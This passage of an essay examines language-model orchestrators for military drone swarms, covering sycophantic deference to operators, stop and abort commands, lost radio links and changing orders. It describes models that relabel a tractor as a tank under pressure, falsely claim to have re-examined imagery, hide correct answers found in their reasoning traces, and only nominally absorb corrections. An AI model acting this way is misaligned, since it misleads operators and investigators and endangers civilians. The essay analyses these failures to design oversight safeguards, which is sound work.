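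This duty wouldn't save the tractor's driver, because an order to attack a tank at the ford is lawful on its face. The operator has mistaken the tractor for a tank, and the driver's life depends on someone challenging that mistake. In a human crew, a gunner could say, "That's no tank," but with an orchestrator, the software may have to flag the mistake.

How much the software helps depends on how often it defers. Suppose an operator misidentifies 10 per cent of vehicles, and an independent checker misses 20 per cent of those errors. Then 2 per cent of all identifications are errors that get past both. If the checker simply agrees with the operator in 60 per cent of the error cases, all of those pass, and it misses 20 per cent of the rest:

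10% × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 6.8%

In 1,000 identifications, the independent checker would stop 80 of the operator's 100 errors, and the deferential one would stop only 32. At the lowest and highest five-turn rates in *SPINE*, 25 and 51 per cent, the errors that pass would make up 4 and about 6 per cent of all identifications.

A checking system that defers to the operator can be worse than no system. Suppose an operator working alone would take a second look and catch 40 of 100 errors. If the operator skips that look because the system agreed, 68 errors get through instead of 60.

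### A tractor becomes a tank

Suppose the operator has authorised attacks on tanks inside the marked square. At 02:56 the system reports one tractor moving towards the ford, and the drones hold fire. The operator has heard on the radio that armour is using this road and says, "That's a tank. Look again." The model replies that on closer examination the vehicle is consistent with a tank. The order now covers the vehicle, so the software prepares an attack.

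The exchange combines several things that make models give way. The operator has named a different answer, which in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. The operator is also in charge, and *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found more sycophancy when a claim came with authority. The picture is grey and blurred, so the model may be unsure of its answer. Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers were divided than on those where it was certain. An operator frightened for soldiers near the river may also make an emotional plea. In Tang and colleagues' study, models weakened their position in 44 per cent of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 22 per cent of those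 that used plain disagreement.

None of this affects the detector. If it scored the vehicle as a tractor at 02:56, it will do so again at 02:57 from the same frame. Only the language model's sentence changes. Engineers could therefore stop the model from rewriting the detector's label. The operator could still overrule the detector, but the system would show "tank" as the operator's judgement and keep "tractor" as the detector's.

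Without that separation, an investigator might find this entry: "02:57, one tank at ford. Operator and system concur." It looks as if the operator and the system reached the same conclusion independently, but the system changed its report to match the operator's only after the operator objected. A rule that reserves the word "confirmed" for reports with two sources wouldn't help if the operator's insistence and the system's revised report counted as the two sources.

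A full transcript would show the reversal but might not show the reason for it. The investigator would need to know whether a new picture arrived between the two reports and whether the detector ran again. The model's own account is poor evidence of either. In one of Huang and Zhang's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it was recalculating, showed no calculation and switched to a wrong answer. A system could likewise report "Imagery re-examined, tank confirmed" without having re-examined the imagery.

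Some models also write out a reasoning trace before they reply, and investigators should want to see it. In *SPINE*, three commercial models exposed such traces. In 50 to 83 per cent of the cases examined where one of these models endorsed a false belief, the trace contained the right answer. One trace described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. An investigator who found "tractor" in the trace and "tank" in the report could show that the system had the correct identification but the operator never received it. Traces don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the detector's log is still the better record.

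### The freedom not to fire

Mutual checking is meant to catch mistakes, but Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that people's capacity to disobey would matter even if there were no mistakes. They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might follow the law better than soldiers do. But the law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets and never requires them, so a soldier who may lawfully fire can still choose not to.

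Shany and Shereshevsky's best example is George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. He once had an enemy soldier in his sights who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers, and Orwell didn't shoot, though the law would have allowed it. An autonomous weapon with the same target would fire, and if armies replaced soldiers with such weapons, they would use force to the full extent the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky think soldiers would then lose the power to act as more than their role, and the people targeted would lose any hope of being spared.

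A soldier who is free to spare an enemy out of pity is also free to kill a prisoner out of anger. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the choice itself is what matters, whatever the motive. That is hard to accept on behalf of villagers who would be safer with the machine. Shany and Shereshevsky do concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that the argument would weaken if engineers built weapons that held back as people sometimes do, though such mercy would still be programmed.

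They treat software differently if it only advises a person. An operator who defers to a recommendation has still made a choice and could have refused, so they think the operator keeps the formal power to choose even under heavy automation bias. By that standard, an orchestrator that agrees with everything the operator says leaves human choice intact.

A system that agrees with the operator removes the choices other people would have made. If a colonel, a lieutenant and a gunner would each independently hold fire in 5 per cent of lawful attacks, at least one of them would do so in about 14 per cent. With one operator and such a system, the figure is 5 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, so the difference would be smaller, but a lawful target's chance of being spared still depends on how many people have to agree to the attack.

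### Should a weapon argue?

A commander could object that a weapon is worse if it argues or refuses. Orders have to produce predictable results, especially when other units' lives depend on them. The operator may have information the software lacks, for example that the enemy has been disguising armoured vehicles as farm machinery. An enemy that learns what makes the drones refuse could paint red crosses on its tanks to protect them. A refusal also follows a rule that engineers wrote months earlier, so it may replace an officer's judgement with a company's.

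These are good reasons not to let software refuse whenever its assessment differs from the operator's, but much weaker reasons not to tell the operator about the difference. Saying "The detector classifies this as a tractor" takes about three seconds and leaves the operator free to go ahead. Holding fire also doesn't always override the operator's command. If the operator set a 500-metre limit at dusk and then orders a strike inside it at three in the morning, a system that holds fire and asks which order applies is enforcing the operator's own instruction.

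Whether challenges become a nuisance depends on how often the operator is wrong. If the operator made 100 errors in 1,000 identifications, the independent checker would challenge 80 of them. If it also wrongly challenged 5 per cent of the 900 correct identifications, it would make another 45 challenges, so 64 per cent of the total would be justified. If the operator made only 10 errors, just 14 per cent of the checker's challenges would be justified, and the operator would soon learn to ignore them.

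Making a model less likely to change its report when the operator disagrees has a similar drawback. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an analysis in which suppressing sycophancy also suppressed agreement with users who were right. If the model misses a tank under a load of hay and won't change its report when the operator correctly recognises it, the report stays wrong.

### Ways to disagree without a veto

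The mildest option is recorded dissent, in which the system does as the operator says but shows "Operator: tank. Detector: tractor." in both the approval prompt and the log. This preserves the operator's authority and gives an investigator an accurate record, but it doesn't protect the tractor's driver if the operator ignores it. A version of the two-challenge rule would offer more protection. The system would state the mismatch once, show the picture if the operator insisted, and pass the decision to a second officer if the two identifications still differed. Under direct attack there may be no time to consult a second officer, so a commander would have to decide beforehand whether the operator could go ahead alone.

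A separate model that has not seen the argument could check the picture, but it should not see any suggested answer either. Yao and colleagues found that merely listing an option ("One of the listed options is B") moved models at least half as far towards it as a professor's endorsement did. The question "Is this a tank?" also suggests an answer, as does an order to attack tanks. The checker should therefore get only the picture and the question "What is this vehicle?" Even then, it may repeat the detector's mistakes if it learned from the same images.

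In the third approach, the system stores its assessment before the operator gives a view. Rabby and colleagues found that a version of this, which they call pressure-blind arbitration, substantially reduced sycophancy. Having the model reason from what is visible in the image worked better still, cutting the sycophancy rate from 27 to 0.7 per cent on one set of images and from 61 to 2 per cent on another. At the ford, the stored assessment might read "large rear wheels, no turret, no tracks", which is harder for an operator to argue away than "tractor". But writing out reasons can also make a model keep a mistake. In Huang and Zhang's tests, full and correct working helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep right answers under pressure, but it also held on to wrong answers more often when the working contained an error.

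The system should still be able to update its report when there is new evidence. If the operator passes on a scout's sighting of a tank, the system can add it as another source, with a name and a time, and leave the first assessment in place. If the operator is certain but offers no new evidence, the report should stay the same, and flying a drone lower is probably the quickest way to settle the question.

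## Changing or stopping a mission after launch

Operators sometimes get a closer look at a target only after approving the attack. Suppose a drone is flying at what the operator believes is a tank beside the ford when another drone's camera shows a red cross on the vehicle's roof. The operator shouts "Stop!" Whether the people inside survive depends on how the software interprets that command and whether it reaches the drone while it can still turn away.

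### Four commands that sound alike

People say "stop" to mean at least four different commands. A pause suspends a task that may resume later. An amendment changes part of the order and leaves the rest in force. A recall brings the drones home, and an abort permanently ends an attack.

| Command | What the drone must do | If it is already diving |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold fire, keep flying and remember its task | Pull up and circle |
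| Amend | Change one item and obey the rest of the order | Turn away if the change rules out its target |
| Recall | Drop the task, fly back and land | Pull up first, or crash somewhere safe if it cannot land |
| Abort | Break off the attack and make the warhead safe | Pull up, or explode in the air away from people |

None of these commands affects a weapon without a radio receiver. Once a drone has dropped an ordinary bomb, the operator cannot change where it lands. A loitering munition can respond for longer because the aircraft itself is the weapon.

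With twelve drones, it is also unclear which ones "stop" applies to. The operator might mean the one that is diving, the two over the ford, the six in the air or all twelve. Combined with the four commands that "stop" could mean, these four groups give sixteen possible readings, though some are unlikely. If the system reads the order too narrowly and sends the command only to the six drones in the air, the planner may launch a replacement from the ground ten minutes later under the old order, which is still in force.

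"Not that one" is even harder to interpret. If three vehicles are at the ford, it could mean that the drones should spare one and attack the other two, or that they should attack nothing until the operator chooses again. "That" probably refers to the vehicle on the screen when the operator began to speak, but the screen may show a different one three seconds later.

When an operator's "stop" is unclear, a sensible rule is for every drone to hold fire and keep flying while the system asks what the operator meant. A vehicle can travel 200 metres during a needless 20-second pause, but that usually matters less than a wrongful strike. It could matter more if soldiers on the near bank are relying on the drones, so a commander should decide before the mission whether to make an exception in that case.

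### What existing weapons allow

Some munitions in service already let an operator cancel an attack. One of the best documented is the Switchblade, an American munition that soldiers launch from a tube. Its operator has to confirm the target while arming it, can call off the attack "within seconds of impact" and can then send it at a target again, according to Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System*. C4ISRNET reports that the operator can also detonate it in flight, but nobody can recover it after launch.

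An official told C4ISRNET that this "wave-off" had prevented civilian casualties in Afghanistan on "more than a dozen occasions", comparing it with mortars and other weapons that nobody can call back. This account is good evidence that the feature is useful, but the official would not give details, so the number of wave-offs that came too late is unknown.

Public descriptions are also vague about how late an operator can abort. Seapower reports that operators can abort "at any time" if they see non-combatants too close to the target, which is a stronger claim than "within seconds of impact". The difference matters because the munition travels far in a few seconds. AeroVironment's page on the larger model, *Switchblade 600*, gives a cruising speed of 70 miles an hour, or about 31 metres a second. At that speed, the munition would be 62 metres away two seconds before impact and 310 metres away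 ten seconds before.

The Israeli Harop can stay up for nine hours, and an operator can supervise it remotely and abort its mission, according to DefenseMirror's *Precision in the Skies*. The Harpy, described in the same article, can also search for up to nine hours, but it finds and attacks radio emitters on its own. Long flights and long distances make the radio link more important. In 2025, AeroVironment launched a Switchblade 600 from a Reaper drone and demonstrated control by satellite, according to its announcement, *AV Switchblade 600 Loitering Munition System Achieves Pivotal Milestone* (2025).

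### Eighteen seconds and 540 metres

An operator directing twelve drones will be slower to cancel an attack than one watching a single munition's camera. Suppose the operator takes 8 seconds to notice the red cross and 3 to speak, the software takes 2 to interpret the words, and the link takes 5 to deliver the command. The total is 18 seconds. At 30 metres a second, the drone flies

30 × (8 + 3 + 2 + 5) = 540 metres

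in that time. If the cross comes into view when the drone is less than 540 metres from the vehicle, the command arrives after the explosion. The real limit is a little further out, because the drone also needs room to pull up.

Pressing a button takes perhaps one second and needs no interpretation, which cuts the total to 14 seconds and the distance to 420 metres. If the link also takes half a second instead of five, the distance falls to 285 metres. Most of the remaining time is the time the operator takes to notice, which a faster interface for giving orders will not reduce.

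The system should broadcast a stop command to all the drones at once. If it sent the command to one drone after another, at five seconds each, the twelfth would receive it 73 seconds after the cross came into view, by which time it could have flown more than two kilometres.

The delay also weakens the rule that drones hold fire if anyone is within 150 metres of the target. A vehicle moving at 36 kilometres per hour covers 180 metres in 18 seconds. To be sure no such vehicle will be within 150 metres of the target at impact, the operator would need to see clear ground for 330 metres around it at the last moment when a stop could still work. After that, only the drone's software can call off the attack, and only if its detector recognises what has changed.

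### When there is no radio link

If the link is down, the operator can't stop the drone, however close it is. The organisers of the American contest expect this to happen. In guidance quoted by Breaking Defense, they say the orchestrator must "function effectively under intermittent connectivity" and may eventually have to run without access to the cloud. A stop button that looks the same whether or not a drone can receive the command would create the "false assumptions of control" that the guidance is meant to prevent. The button should show how many drones are in contact and when each of the others last replied.

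A lost link can also cut a vehicle off from the model that interprets its orders. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025), Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues tested a ground robot that sent its planning questions to GPT-4o over a network. One mission failed because the robot lost communications and could no longer plan.

Somebody therefore has to decide before launch what the drones will do when contact is lost. There are four main choices.

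| Default | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The river stays guarded, even under jamming | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack |
| Hold fire and circle | People near the ford | Tanks cross while the batteries run down |
| Return | The drones, and people near the ford | Nobody guards the river, and the enemy may follow the drones to the operator |
| Let the authority to attack expire | The mission, during short breaks in contact | Attacks go unsupervised until the time runs out, and then tanks can cross |

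Letting drones continue after they lose their link gives the software the most freedom when nobody can correct it. Commanders will still be tempted to choose "continue", because if the drones hold or return instead, an enemy can stop the mission by jamming them. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that can't stay within its intended limits to stop or seek further input, and without a link it can only stop.

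Expiry is the best compromise if the time limit is short. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a similar rule for military AI agents. An agent that misses a check-in may take only reversible actions until contact resumes, so a drone could keep filming but not attack. In Sahoo's invented example, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing and check in every 15 minutes. That may be often enough for surveillance, but a vehicle moving at 36 kilometres per hour covers nine kilometres in that time. If ordinary breaks in contact last up to 40 seconds, a one-minute limit would outlast them, and the vehicle could travel only 600 metres before the authority expired.

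What a drone does by default when its link fails should also depend on the order. If it is already diving at a tank that the operator has just chosen, it can carry on, as a shell would. Permission to attack any tank that turns up should lapse when the link fails. The drones could then hold fire and keep watching until their batteries force them to return. A Switchblade can't land, so its operator would have to choose a safe place beforehand for it to come down.

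### Orders that change several times

Even with a perfect link, the language model has to work out which instructions still apply. In one night, the operator may widen the no-go area, permit one exception, withdraw it and move the drones to another bridge. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes between breaking an instruction that is still in force and following one that has lapsed. A test that counts only the first error will miss a drone that is still acting on a permission that has lapsed. Exceptions are especially easy to mishandle, because "just this once" should suspend a rule and then restore it.

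Models have trouble even when the user changes nothing and only gives the details one at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance dropped by an average of 39 per cent compared with giving the whole instruction at once. The models' best results were nearly as good, but they were much less consistent. They tended to guess at missing details early and then rely on their own wrong answers. An operator who gives the river order piece by piece, in answer to questions, is having this kind of conversation.

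Newer models still have the problem, though its severity depends on the kind of change. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found that GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99 to 80.5 per cent after six changes of various kinds. Accuracy was 97 per cent after two revised details and 87.5 per cent after two switches to a different task. By analogy, changing a distance from 500 metres to 800 should be fairly safe, but changing "attack tanks" to "only watch" deserves more care.

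A change that the operator considers and rejects can also cause errors. Suppose the operator says, "Shrink the no-go area to 300 metres," and then, "No, leave it at 500." *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this pattern on eight models with 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, databases and software commands. Accuracy was 55.4 per cent in an ordinary conversation, 49.9 per cent when the user accepted a proposed change and 47.4 per cent when the user rejected it. About 60 per cent of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected content. Adding two messages that clarified a requirement without changing it also lowered accuracy, to 51 per cent, so clarifying questions can do some harm as well as good. One recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, did slightly better on software commands after a rejected change, but it got only about half of them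 right with or without one.

Small models may be particularly prone to following instructions that have been withdrawn. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) had models write programs under several extra instructions and then withdrew one. A small model still followed the withdrawn instruction in about 1 per cent of cases when there had been two extra instructions and in 40 per cent when there had been eight, while two stronger models never did. Some programs included the unwanted part next to a comment that it was gone. This tendency is a further drawback of the small models that offline systems may need.

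Long conversations add to the difficulty. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 50-turn conversations in which users added or replaced instructions at random. Average accuracy fell by 27 per cent from the first turn to the last. When a new instruction replaced an old one, accuracy returned to its starting level, then fell faster than before. This suggests that operators may do better to give the model a complete new order from time to time than to keep adding corrections to the old one.

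All these tests scored text, programs or software commands, so their rates don't carry over directly to drones. Agents that had already begun to act also often failed to adapt to new instructions. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models partway through tasks on websites. When users added a requirement, the best model met the final request in about 50 per cent of cases within ten further actions, and in 55 per cent within thirty. Some failures were due to the difficulty of the tasks, but an agent that hasn't adapted after ten actions probably won't adapt later.

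### Robots that finish the old task first

Trials with robots show why a vehicle should stop before it replans. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*, tested 13 versions of models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. In simulation, the models completed 95.8 per cent of their original tasks on average. When the instruction changed partway through to a different object, they succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time. Success rose to between 36 and 69 per cent when only the destination changed, because the robot could keep hold of the same object.

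Even the successes would be alarming in a weapon. One model handled the new object 192 times, but in 184 of those it finished the old task first. A drone that did the same after "not that one" would attack the wrong vehicle and have nothing left for the right one. An orchestrator that sends commands to ordinary autopilots may not have this flaw, but a test that checks only whether the robot eventually reaches the new goal would not detect it.

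When a simple, fixed script made the arm let go and move back before trying again, success after the robot had grasped an object rose from 2 to 38 per cent for one model and from 8 to 48 per cent for another. However, the arm dropped the object in 49 of 50 trials with each model. *RoboThink* (2026) reports a larger gain from retracing the robot's steps before starting the corrected task, which raised success from 7 to 91 per cent for one model. A drone can fly back the way it came, but this does not undo an explosion.

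Spoken corrections work on some real robots. A user of *Hi Robot* (2025) can interrupt at any point, and the robot immediately re-evaluates its plan and may confirm the change aloud. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), a robot told "Take a bigger one" put down its screwdriver and fetched a larger one. In other trials it replanned when nothing was wrong. In missions run by Cladera and colleagues, operators redirected a ground robot 21 times in 35 minutes and 19 times in 40 minutes, about once every two minutes. The robot worked on its own at least 90 per cent of the time. These results are encouraging for steering a search, but the team didn't measure how quickly the robot abandoned an old task.

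### A stop outside the language model

The most useful safeguard is a fixed stop command that bypasses the language model. A button, or one reserved word with its own simple recogniser, would send the same signal to every drone, and each drone's flight software would then hold fire. The reserved word shouldn't be "stop", since an operator might say "stop them at the bridge". The signal also needs authentication, or an enemy could send it.

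There are good reasons not to route this command through a model. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models told to answer at once sometimes kept reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times longer. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) found that letting users correct a robot with a single button raised its success rate and made them less anxious. Operators at the river would have reason to feel calmer only if the button works.

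A fixed stop can't single out one target to spare. The operator would use it to make every drone hold fire, then explain the change in ordinary language while no drone is attacking. The language model must not be able to lift the stop by itself. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, counts it as a failure if an agent resumes without clearance or acknowledges a pause but keeps acting.

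After an amendment, the system should read back what changed and what did not: "No-go area now 800 metres, was 500. Still tanks only, inside the square, until three." The readback should come from the stored order that the drones will follow, because Zhu's programs show that a model can describe a change without making it. Zhu also had software keep a list of instructions and rebuild the full order from those still in force. This reduced the rate at which models obeyed withdrawn instructions by 19 percentage points compared with checking each answer and retrying. Adding a one-sentence note about the cancellation produced about a third of that reduction. Tack and colleagues found that restating the user's full current request raised GPT 5.5's accuracy after task switches from 65 to 75 per cent on database questions. The model scored 80 per cent when it received everything at once. Readback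 therefore helps the model as well as the operator, but it doesn't make the model reliable.

The operator also needs confirmation from each vehicle. If each drone has a 99 per cent chance of receiving a stop command, all twelve receive it only 89 per cent of the time. The system should report a count of replies, such as "Eleven holding, no reply from drone 7," rather than "All drones stopped." Replies add another five seconds, so the operator would know the result 23 seconds after the danger appeared. They also produce radio signals that an enemy could detect.

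A drone's reply to an order proves only that the order arrived. Sahoo warns of "correction absorption", in which an agent accepts a correction but barely changes what it does. In the invented river mission, one drone acknowledges an order to ignore a false target but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from it. Each drone should therefore report its heading and whether its warhead is armed. Sahoo also suggests sending small, harmless corrections from time to time to see whether the agents obey. Asking a drone to climb 20 metres, for example, would reveal a problem before the operator needed to stop it.

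### Is a veto enough?

Suppose all of this works, and the software chooses the targets while the operator can stop any attack. Anthropic reportedly relied on this kind of power when it defended its bid, arguing that a human could still monitor the swarm and stop it. The arrangement has some merit, because an operator who studies the situation, knows that a strike will follow unless they intervene, and chooses not to intervene has made a decision. That decision may be better than a tired operator's approval.

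A veto rule and an approval rule have opposite results when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose an operator has time to consider 70 of every 100 proposed attacks. If each attack needs approval, the other 30 don't happen. If the operator has only a veto, all 30 go ahead without anyone having judged them. When the operator is asleep, busy with another drone or cut off by jamming, a system that needs approval attacks nothing, while one that can only be vetoed attacks everything it proposes. The approval rule will sometimes let tanks across, which is a real military loss, but it prevents attacks from going ahead just because the operator didn't respond.

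Many veto periods would also be too short to use. A system might announce "engaging in ten seconds unless you object" and be unable to turn the drone away after that. Speaking, interpretation and transmission would take all ten seconds, leaving the operator no time to look at the target. Even with a button, the operator would have only four seconds to understand the report and reach a judgement.

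A crew defending against incoming missiles has only seconds to act, so a short veto may be the most it can have, and the missiles carry no people. The vehicles at the river do carry people, and the drones will often see these vehicles minutes before they reach the ford.

A veto is valuable when it lets a person reverse their decision to attack a particular vehicle. The Switchblade's operator confirms the target first and can then call off the attack if a child runs into view. If the orchestrator picks the vehicle and the operator can only object, the operator may still save the child, but no human has decided to kill the people in the vehicle.
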